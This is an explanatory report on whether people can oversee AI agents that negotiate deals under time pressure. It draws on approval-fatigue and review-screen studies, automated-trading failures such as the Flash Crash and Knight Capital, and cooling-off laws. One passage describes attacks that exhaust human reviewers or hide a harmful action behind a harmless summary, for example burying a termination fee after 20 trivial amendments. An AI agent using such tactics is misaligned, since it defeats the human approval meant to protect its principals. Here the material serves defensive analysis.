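If the offer is good for a week, *q* is practically zero, so reading costs only $20 and she should do it. With the 10-minute expiry, she can't finish a full reading before the deadline and has to hope the firm will renew the offer. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that it won't, the expected cost of reading is $20 + 0.3 × $900, or $290. Even a careful owner would then be right to skip the full reading.

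A false deadline can also have this effect, because a full reading stops being worthwhile once she believes there is more than an 11% chance of losing the offer. If her only alternative is to repair the old oven, she could lose her whole $2,880 gain, and the threshold falls to 3.5%.

A dishonest firm could exploit this. When customers have a week, reading the whole lease is worthwhile if more than about 0.8% of leases contain the bad clause. When they think there is a 30% chance of losing the offer, the threshold rises to 12%. The firm could put the clause in 10% of its leases, and its hurried customers would still have no reason to read to the end.

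The owner can compromise by reading for 10 minutes before approving. She would get through half the contract, and if the clause could be anywhere in it, she would have a 30% chance of finding it. That chance is worth $60 and costs $10 of her time, so she does better by skimming than by approving blindly. But her net benefit is only half of what she would get from a full reading without a deadline. She can improve her odds by starting with the clauses on fees and termination.

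All of this depends on the 60% catch rate, which is a guess. Experiments suggest the real rate varies enormously with what people see and how often somebody asks them.

### How often people catch a bad proposal

Some of the best data come from coding agents, because they often ask for approval. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

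A more direct test involved 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

If the owner caught bad clauses 13.6% of the time, reading the lease would be worth $27 to her, slightly more than the $20 it costs. If she caught them only 5% of the time, reading it would be worth $10, which is less than it costs.

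Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. The figures also come from coding rather than negotiation. A programmer may get dozens or hundreds of requests a day, while the bakery owner signs a lease every few years.

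The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Some probably did so because they wanted something different, not because they had spotted a danger. Still, people seem to check a whole proposal more carefully than a single step. A finished lease is more like a plan, which is encouraging for the owner. An employee who approves every counteroffer in every negotiation, as some purchasing teams do at first, is closer to the programmer approving commands. Seeing the terms one at a time helps only if the employee keeps reading them after dozens of approvals.

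Many people respond to constant approval requests by turning them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's data on agents in use, in which experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users still supervise the agent, but they watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which is difficult to do in a negotiation that lasts 90 seconds.

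The same report mentions Google DeepMind's work on attacks that tire reviewers out or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. In the oven lease, the firm's agent could send 20 trivial amendments for approval, such as a new delivery hour or a corrected postcode, and then put the termination fee in the 21st.

Fatigue can also mislead the owner's agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners supervised agents more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in the tool and the time pressure. It warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the owner barely checked three contracts that renew automatically before approving them, her agent shouldn't conclude that she likes automatic renewal.

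### Better information takes longer to read

The information on the approval screen makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny actions that an AI agent proposed in e-mail, shared documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions broke a rule the user had set.

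Some violations were hard to see. In one example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices, which the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

Four groups of 20 volunteers each saw a different screen. The first screen showed a short description of the action, and the second showed its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in a sentence or two.

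| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers caught 45% of the bad requests with the worst screen and 76% with the best, so the model's 60% isn't absurd. They probably did so much better than Anthropic's testers because approving or denying was their only task and half the requests were bad. The owner, who might see one bad lease in 20, has less reason to be alert.

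The experiment had no time limit. People who saw more information took longer and found the work more demanding. They took about twice as long with the two fullest screens as with the short description, so even a one-line action needed more than half a minute of attention. The difference between those two screens could be due to chance.

A message from the owner's agent that reads "three years, $620 a month, servicing included" is like the short description. Suppose the owner told her agent last week that she might move to a new building next year. The $2,500 termination fee is then the most important term in the lease, but she will notice this only if she connects the fee to her possible move. If the message put her remark next to the fee, she could see the problem in seconds.

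Reviewers still miss some violations when they are told a request's effect. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the two most detailed screens. Contracts contain many such links, for instance when a definition on page 1 changes a fee on page 9.

### Reviewers also reject good deals

Better-informed reviewers in that experiment also turned down slightly more of the harmless requests, about 14% with the best screen. The model above leaves this out. If the owner rejects a fraction *f* of good leases by mistake, reading costs her a further

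(1 − *p*) × *f* × *S*

With *f* at 14%, that is 0.95 × 0.14 × $900, or about $120, which cancels the entire benefit of reading. Her mistakes cost much less if she has time to ask questions. When a clause worries her for no good reason, the firm's agent can explain it in a minute and she can still sign. With only seconds left, she has to act on the worry or ignore it.

In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people overruled good advice. Groups seemed to do better with the Delegate, which made moves for the players, than with the Advisor or the Coach, which left the decision to them.

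Players who asked the Advisor for help with an offer sent the recommended one unchanged 71% of the time. When they changed it, they more often made the trade smaller than larger. With the Coach, only about 30% revised their offer after hearing its comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their original answer 96% of the time.

These players gave their approvals some thought. They had an opinion before they saw the advice, the offers fitted on one line, and their own money was at stake. But they had little time, because each proposal turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI took more than 10 of them to respond. The researchers suspect that this pushed people towards quick moves of their own and made the Advisor and the Coach look less useful than they are.

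Zhu and colleagues blame this "human filter" for the weaker results with the Advisor and the Coach. In Advisor games, accepted trades that began with AI help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that players proposed unaided. But the AI-assisted trades were nearly as good as those in Delegate games, which averaged 3.29. Most of the difference between Advisor and Delegate games came from the unaided trades, which for some reason were much better in Delegate games, at 3.11. So it isn't clear that human review made the AI's offers worse. Players also chose when to ask for help, and may have done so when a good trade was easier to find.

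### Checking against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested whether people rely more on AI advice when they have less time to check it. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In an experiment with 316 people, half worked for 20 minutes without a visible clock. The other half saw two timers, one for the whole session and one suggesting that they spend no more than 60 seconds on each puzzle.

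The measure of over-reliance was how often people gave the AI's answer when a better one existed.

| Help from the AI | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 66% | 51% |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |

When people saw the advice together with the puzzle, the timers cut the average time per answer from 76 seconds to 41 and clearly increased over-reliance on the advice. People who had to answer on their own before seeing the advice also sped up, from 79 seconds to 55, but they copied fewer mistakes from it than the first group did.

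Timers lowered people's accuracy by 15 percentage points when they had no advice, but barely lowered it when they had advice from the AI, because the AI was usually right. It may therefore make sense for someone in a hurry to rely on an agent's summary, but the summary might miss the problem in a lease that has one.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, found no clear rise in over-reliance. Each person switched between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who had already worked with a timer kept working fast without one, which made the comparison less clear. If the same happens outside the laboratory, an owner who is used to 10-minute offers may rush through one that stays open for a month.

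Time pressure can make experts rely more on AI too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

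The AI's estimates made the experts more accurate overall, with or without the countdown. But wrong estimates sometimes led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for a genetic test. This happened in 19 of 280 cases (7%) in each condition. The resulting errors averaged 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but there were too few cases to be sure of the difference.

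Other studies have found conflicting effects of time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. Giving them less time for that last step usually made them rely on the advice less. This may be because people short of time stick to a choice they have already made, but copy the AI if they haven't made one. If so, the owner is better protected when she decides what she wants before her agent's summary arrives.

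### More time helps those who read first

An experiment with a settlement offer is closer to the oven lease than the puzzles and images are, since those take a minute at most. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine that they sat on a city council. A company that had polluted the water was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and had to write an essay saying whether the city should accept and why.

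Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. People in a trial run without a limit had taken 20 minutes on average, so the shorter limit gave participants, like the bakery owner, about half the time they needed. Some could question a chatbot about the documents, either throughout or only during the first or last third of the session. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for errors.

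| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People with 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while people with 30 minutes did better if they began without it, although none of the differences between groups at 30 minutes was statistically significant on its own. The groups differed most clearly in how much they gained from the extra 20 minutes. People who began on their own gained between three and four points, those who had the chatbot throughout gained 1.2, and those who had it only at the start gained 0.7, which could be chance.

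People who started with the chatbot seem to have stopped looking for themselves. When they had the longer limit, they added almost no arguments beyond those the chatbot had given them, while the others added about two. People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Yet participants' ratings of their own critical thinking were similar in every group, so they probably didn't notice the difference.

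The scores measure how well people argued, not whether they made the right decision. The chatbot was also neutral, whereas the owner's agent would be describing a deal it had negotiated itself. But the experiment suggests that a longer approval window helps less than it seems to if the owner spends it on her agent's summary. She should probably start with the summary if she has only 10 minutes, but if she has a day, she should read the lease first and then ask the agent about it.

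Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot for the last third gave arguments that were less one-sided than those who never had it. Some of them had written only about reasons to reject the offer, then added reasons to accept it after they got the chatbot.

### Would she notice a bad deal afterwards?

If checking in advance is too slow, the owner could let her agent close the deal and look at the result later. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some idea of what she would notice. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100, let agents buy and sell their belongings on an internal market. An agent first interviewed them about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then traded without further input or approval from the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

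The researchers also ran three other versions of the market that didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

The weaker agents got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals than those with Haiku.

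But people rated the two models' deals as about equally fair. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their overall result with Opus and 11 preferred the one with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Some of this is understandable, because the overall results contained different goods and a person might reasonably prefer things they wanted at slightly worse prices. People who had volunteered for their employer's experiment may also not have thought a few dollars worth complaining about. Even so, people who saw the results of all four markets side by side gave little sign of noticing which agent had served them better.

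People could notice other mistakes. One employee's agent bought the same snowboard that the employee already owned, which is easy to spot before or after the deal. A price that is somewhat too high, such as $620 a month for a lease instead of $600, is harder to notice because nothing about the purchase looks wrong.

In the model, a right to cancel after signing would remove *q* × *S*, because the owner could no longer lose the offer by reading slowly, so reading would cost her only the $20 of her time. The right to cancel would not improve *d*, her chance of spotting the problem. To spot a bad clause, she would still have to read the lease, and to spot a bad price, she would need something to compare it with, such as a rival quote or a record of what other bakeries pay.

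## What did automated trading show about systems faster than their supervisors?

Long before AI agents could negotiate a lease, trading firms had the bakery owner's problem of supervising software that acts faster than a person can read. Their programs bought and sold in thousandths of a second, while the people in charge needed minutes to work out what was going on. The records of what went wrong are unusually good because exchanges log every trade and regulators can demand the logs.

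### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth about $55,000 whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their account at length.

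At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Prices were already swinging that day, and buyers were scarce. Press reports named the company as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

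A program did the selling. Each minute it sold 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it sold 900 in the next, and if 30,000 did, it sold 2,700. This rule kept the seller a small part of the market, but it also made the program sell faster in a panic, when traders pass contracts quickly from one to the next and volume rises even if nobody wants to keep them. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute.

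At first, fast trading firms and some long-term investors bought E-minis. Arbitrageurs did too, while selling the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The buyers then withdrew, and less than 14 minutes into the sale, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard applies when a chain of waiting orders would move the price more than 6 index points, a little over half a percent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then held an auction to set a starting price and resumed normal trading. The price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back where it had been.

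The five-second pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the crash. It probably helped because it gave programs willing to buy time to place orders while nobody could sell. One event can't prove that, since the price was also low enough by then to attract buyers anyway. The size of the fund's order was clearly not the whole problem. The fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading resumed, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund must therefore have sold more contracts during the recovery than during the crash.

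Some individual shares fared much worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from ordinary customers, and some of these were stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. Such a mandate is dangerous because it doesn't set the lowest price to accept. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards.

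### The fastest traders behaved normally

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fastest traders among the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that week. They picked out the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little, and classified the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, these 16 accounts did 34% of all trading.

The high-frequency traders could not have absorbed the fund's order. Their combined holdings never went above about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the combined total with slower market makers stayed below 6,000. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Just before the pause, the high-frequency traders also quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

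More surprisingly, the fast traders' behaviour didn't change during the crash. On the three earlier days, they tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell. The statistical relationship between their holdings and the price stayed the same during the crash, while the relationship for slower market makers changed. An alarm set to detect unusual behaviour in a fast trader's program might therefore not have gone off. The bakery owner could have the same problem, since her agent may do exactly what it did in testing and still get a bad result because the market or the other side is unusual.

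Researchers still disagree about parts of what happened. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues review, argue that the usual link between the price of the E-mini and that of a fund tracking the same index may have broken down, which would have left fewer arbitrageurs coming in to buy. Nanex, a data company, argued that the mutual fund company never sent orders to sell immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of this kind.

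### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The program in the Flash Crash followed its instructions, but two years later a program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, did something nobody had asked it to do. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

| When | What happened |
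|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using an order program called Power Peg but leaves it on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the function that tells Power Peg when an order is complete, and doesn't retest the program |
| From July 27, 2012 | A technician installs new software on seven of eight servers and misses the last one; nobody checks |
| August 1, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff e-mails that mention the error "Power Peg disabled", 97 of them before the market opens |
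| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and new customer orders set off Power Peg on the eighth server |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders |

Brokers' software splits a customer's order into smaller ones and should stop once it has bought or sold enough. Power Peg could no longer detect when it had reached that point, so it kept sending orders. From 212 small customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

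Knight had people watching, and e-mails that could have warned them arrived almost an hour and a half before the market opened. But nobody had designed the e-mails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw huge positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. They also couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

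Knight's staff then naturally suspected the new software, because it was what had changed that day. They removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff looked for the cause while the orders kept going out.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. A working limit could therefore have stopped the program in about a second, but people took 45 minutes. Knight had a similar failure ten months earlier, when a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't check whether its other systems could send bad orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the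 first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

The bakery owner's agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it negotiates with five leasing firms at once, loses track of having accepted an offer, and signs all five leases at $620 a month. The four extra leases commit her to $89,280. Five messages on her phone would probably not prevent this, just as Knight's e-mails did not prevent its losses. A check that blocks the agent from signing a second lease would work even if she wasn't watching.

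### A crash without a pause

The closest recent parallel to the Flash Crash came from cryptocurrency. On October 10, 2025, after a threat of 100% tariffs on China, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions built with borrowed money in about a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). Suppose a trader puts up $1,000, borrows $9,000 and buys $10,000 worth of bitcoin. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's software sells the position before the price falls that far, without asking the trader. The sale lowers the price a little, which can trigger the forced sale of another trader's position.

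SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's newsletter, reports that at least 1.6 million accounts lost positions this way. *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, from the investor newsletter insights4vc, adds that market makers withdrew and that technical failures kept many traders from adding money to save their positions. It also reports that some exchanges ran so short of buyers that they closed winning positions too. The investor newsletter's details deserve some caution, but buyers disappeared in the same way in 2010.

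Crypto exchanges have no automatic halts like those on stock exchanges. Halts might not have prevented the crash, though, and SKrypto notes that people still dispute its main cause. Crypto trades on many separate exchanges, so a halt on one might only have moved the selling to another. Like the bakery owner, the traders had agreed in advance to let software act for them, and many couldn't step in once it started.

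All these failures involved fairly simple programs. AI agents that choose their own trades are still uncommon. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed what could happen as they spread in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Computer Weekly). She also said that relying on a person to check everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic" (quoted in Banking Exchange, *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*). Possible alternatives include circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market (Euronext).

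Breeden's main worry was that many agents might respond to the same event in the same way. In November, her colleague Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could also collude and make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These are forecasts by officials whose job is to look for such risks, and no crash caused by AI agents has tested them yet.

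### When a pause makes people hurry

Regulators usually respond to a crash by pausing trading. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for single stocks whose price had moved 10%. *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) describes a 20-minute halt in South Korea's two main stock markets on October 15, 2026. Twenty minutes is long enough for people to read the news, call a client or turn off a faulty program, unlike the five-second pause in 2010.

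China's experience is the best-known argument against such halts. At the start of 2016, its stock exchanges adopted a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved 5%, and ended trading for the day if it moved 7%. On January 4, the rule's first day, the market fell far enough to trigger both halts. It did so again on January 7, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening, including the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

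Critics of circuit breakers argue that the prospect of a halt can speed up selling, a problem they call the magnet effect. Suppose an investor needs to sell some shares by the end of the week, and the market is down 4.5% on Tuesday. Without a halt, she might wait for a better price. But if trading may stop at 5%, she could be stuck with the shares while the news gets worse, so she sells now. Others do the same, and their selling triggers the halt. After the first pause in China, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to do it at once.

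Negotiators with a fixed deadline tend to hold out until the last few seconds. Here, acting brings the deadline closer, so people rush to act first. A leasing firm could create a similar rush by announcing that its current rent ends after three more customers sign. If all the bakeries' agents see the message, each has a reason to sign before the others.

It is hard to say how much of China's crash the rule caused, because prices were already falling for other reasons. The distance between the limits probably mattered too. The US halts the whole market at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, US shares hit the first limit on four days but never reached the second. The magnet effect therefore seems a better argument against setting two limits close together than against pauses in general.

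A price limit is a gentler measure that lets trading continue, but only within a set range. It can fail when the true value has moved outside that range. If bad news halves what a company is worth but the limit lets its shares fall only 10%, nobody will buy at the permitted price, and owners who want to sell can't. Participants at an SEC roundtable raised this objection to limits proposed for round-the-clock trading, according to *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026).

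### What being first is worth

Crashes are rare, but fast traders may profit from slower ones every minute of an ordinary day. Suppose a trader offers to sell a share at £10.00, and news arrives that makes it worth £10.02. Anyone who gets an order in before the trader cancels the offer can buy at the old price and make two pence. The news is public, so the winner can profit just by being faster, without understanding the news any better than the losers.

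Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how often traders race each other to make the same trade. Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, because failed orders are not recorded in the list of orders. The researchers obtained every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange concerning 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including the replies telling traders they were too late.

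Shares in a typical company among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it first. Races made up about 22% of trading in these companies. Six firms won 82% of them, and on balance they took money from slower firms whose offers were out of date.

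Each race was worth only about £2 on average, and in about a fifth of them the winner had lost money a second later. But these small sums add up, because traders who expect to lose some races charge everyone else a little more. An investor trading £10,000 of shares paid a little over £3 to trade immediately. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this cost would be 17%, or about 53 pence, lower without the races. If other stock markets resemble London's in 2015, the races are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide.

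These amounts are small compared with what investors have gained from automation. Aquilina and colleagues point out that electronic trading has clearly reduced the cost of trading, though mostly before about 2005. A slow investor can therefore lose a little to faster traders and still be better off than when people did all the trading.

### Slowing orders down, or collecting them

Some exchanges have tried to stop the races by delaying orders. If every message waits equally long, the fastest trader still wins, so the delay has to be selective. An exchange could wait 1,000 microseconds (a thousandth of a second) before processing orders that accept an existing offer, but process cancellations at once. A trader with an outdated offer would then have 1,000 microseconds to withdraw it, when these races are usually decided by 10 or less.

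The disadvantage of such a delay is that an offer on the screen becomes less reliable. A trader who sees that someone is about to accept can cancel just in time, as if the leasing firm could take back its offer after the owner pressed "approve". Exchanges in the US and London proposed various delays between 2015 and 2019, and Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators about them. There are no good before-and-after measurements, so the case for delays rests mainly on the reasoning behind them.

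Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change in 2015. They argued that the races happen because exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one by one. Even if ten traders with identical equipment see the same news at the same moment, one of them trades first and takes the profit. They suggested frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes them together at a single price.

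With batches of a tenth of a second, the trader offering shares at £10.00 usually has time to cancel. If the offer is still there when the batch closes, buyers have to compete on price, which pushes it up towards £10.02. A lead of ten millionths of a second matters only if the news arrives in the last ten millionths of a second before the batch closes. That would happen about once in 10,000 times, so firms would have little reason to spend money on being slightly faster.

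The 17% saving is a calculation of what would happen if the races disappeared, not a measurement from an exchange that made the change. It leaves out the possibility that traders would move their business to exchanges that still trade continuously. Auctions can also go wrong if trading programs aren't ready for them. In October 2026, the head of India's National Stock Exchange blamed traders' algorithms for turmoil in the auction that sets its closing prices. *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (Lai, 2026) reports that he told traders to retrain the algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the auction. A single closing auction is quite different from ten auctions a second, but the episode shows that a good rule can fail at first if everyone's software was built for a different one.

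### An oven lease is not a stock market

Most of these remedies depend on an exchange that every order passes through. The exchange can stop everyone at the same moment, change the sequence in which it handles messages and cancel obviously mistaken trades. Nobody has that power over two agents negotiating a lease. If the owner's agent pauses for 20 minutes, the leasing firm's agent can keep talking to other customers, and nobody will cancel the lease even if its termination fee is absurd.

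Shares of the same company are also identical, so the price alone is enough to show that something is wrong. An exchange can set a limit at a 5% fall because everyone can see the previous price. The oven lease has no previous price, and the clause that hurts the owner may not affect the rent. An alarm based only on the rent would not go off for a lease at $620 a month with a $2,500 fee on page 9.

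A pause also helps in a different way when there are many traders. When the E-mini stopped for five seconds, other buyers could see the low price and step in. In a private negotiation, only the party who made an offer can improve it, so a pause is useful only if the owner reads the offer during it or her agent gets a rival quote. Five seconds might be long enough for her agent to get the quote, but not for her to read the offer. The E-mini also regained nearly all its loss within half an hour, but she can't count on a similar recovery from a bad 36-month lease.

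On the other hand, one bakery's bad lease doesn't usually harm other bakeries. It could if thousands of them used agents built on the same model, which is Breeden's worry about trading. If all those agents accepted the same misleading clause, leasing firms would soon put it in every contract.

The lessons of Knight's failure apply best to negotiation between AI agents, because the failure had little to do with the stock market. A limit has to block an action before it happens, a warning has to reach someone who knows how to respond, and someone needs the authority to switch the system off before knowing what is wrong with it. These safeguards don't require a central operator or the counterpart's consent. The Flash Crash also showed that an instruction to buy or sell needs a worst acceptable price, even if the person giving it can't imagine the price getting that bad.

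Leasing has a counterpart to the races for outdated prices, though here the faster side may be the customer. A leasing firm loses money on an open quote when customers check the market and accept the old rent only after rents have gone up. An agent that checks every minute will catch every rise, whereas a busy owner who signs without checking costs the firm nothing on average, because the firm's gains and losses cancel out.

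If most customers had such agents, the firm would have to shorten its quotes or charge more for them, just as traders in London charge everyone a little extra because of the races. Customers' fast agents could therefore leave slower owners with less time to decide, even if no leasing firm tried to rush them. Conversely, if customers' agents take the first proposal they receive, leasing firms may spend money on faster replies instead of lower rents.

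## Do cooling-off periods help, and do they cover deals made by agents?

The law can give a buyer time that the seller can't take away, through two kinds of cooling-off period. A waiting period delays when a deal becomes binding, and a withdrawal right lets the buyer cancel for a set time afterwards without giving a reason. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these rules for people who do their own buying, so the rules fit awkwardly when an agent signs the deal.

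### Time before the deal or after it

A withdrawal right is better than a waiting period when the pressure comes from a real external deadline or a daily loss. If the bakery owner's failing oven costs her $60 a day, a 14-day waiting period before she could lease another would cost her $840. With a 14-day withdrawal right, the new oven could arrive the day after she signs, provided the firm is willing to deliver before the right expires.

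A right to cancel also deals with an expiry that the firm has chosen. The owner could accept within the 10 minutes, read the lease that evening, collect rival quotes during the week and cancel if one of them is better. In Niederle and Roth's job market, exploding offers likewise did much less harm once applicants could back out. A waiting period helps against a short expiry only if the firm has to keep its offer open throughout, because otherwise the offer may expire before she can accept it.

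The EU's Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 requires member states to give borrowers at least seven days, either to reflect before signing or to withdraw afterwards. During a reflection period, the offer binds the lender. Borrowers can normally accept early, but a country may forbid this for up to the first 10 days. Such a ban protects people who would otherwise sign at once under pressure from a salesperson.

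The two kinds of rule also differ in what happens if the owner does nothing. A lease that needs her confirmation at the end of a waiting period never takes effect if she forgets to confirm it, but a lease with a withdrawal right binds her for 36 months if she forgets to cancel. An app that hurries her into pressing "approve" can therefore still harm her when she has a right to cancel, because she has to remember to use it.

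### Who gets three days and who gets 14

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule lets a buyer cancel until midnight on the third business day after the sale. It covers sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home, and of $130 or more at temporary premises such as a hotel room or a fairground. The seller must tell the buyer about the right to cancel, provide two copies of a cancellation form and refund any payment within 10 business days of cancellation. The rule doesn't cover sales made entirely online, by post or by telephone, so it wouldn't apply to a deal between two agents.

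The EU's Consumer Rights Directive is much broader. It gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made at a distance, including online purchases, or away from the seller's premises. The period starts when the goods arrive or, for services, on the day of the contract. If the seller doesn't tell the consumer about the right, the period can run up to 12 months longer.

Travel is one of the first things people might ask an agent to arrange, but the right to withdraw doesn't cover plane tickets, or hotel bookings and car rentals for specific dates. If an agent books the wrong weekend, the consumer can't use this right to cancel. The right also doesn't cover goods made to the consumer's own specifications. With digital content, such as a film, consumers can lose the right as soon as the download begins, if they agreed to that.

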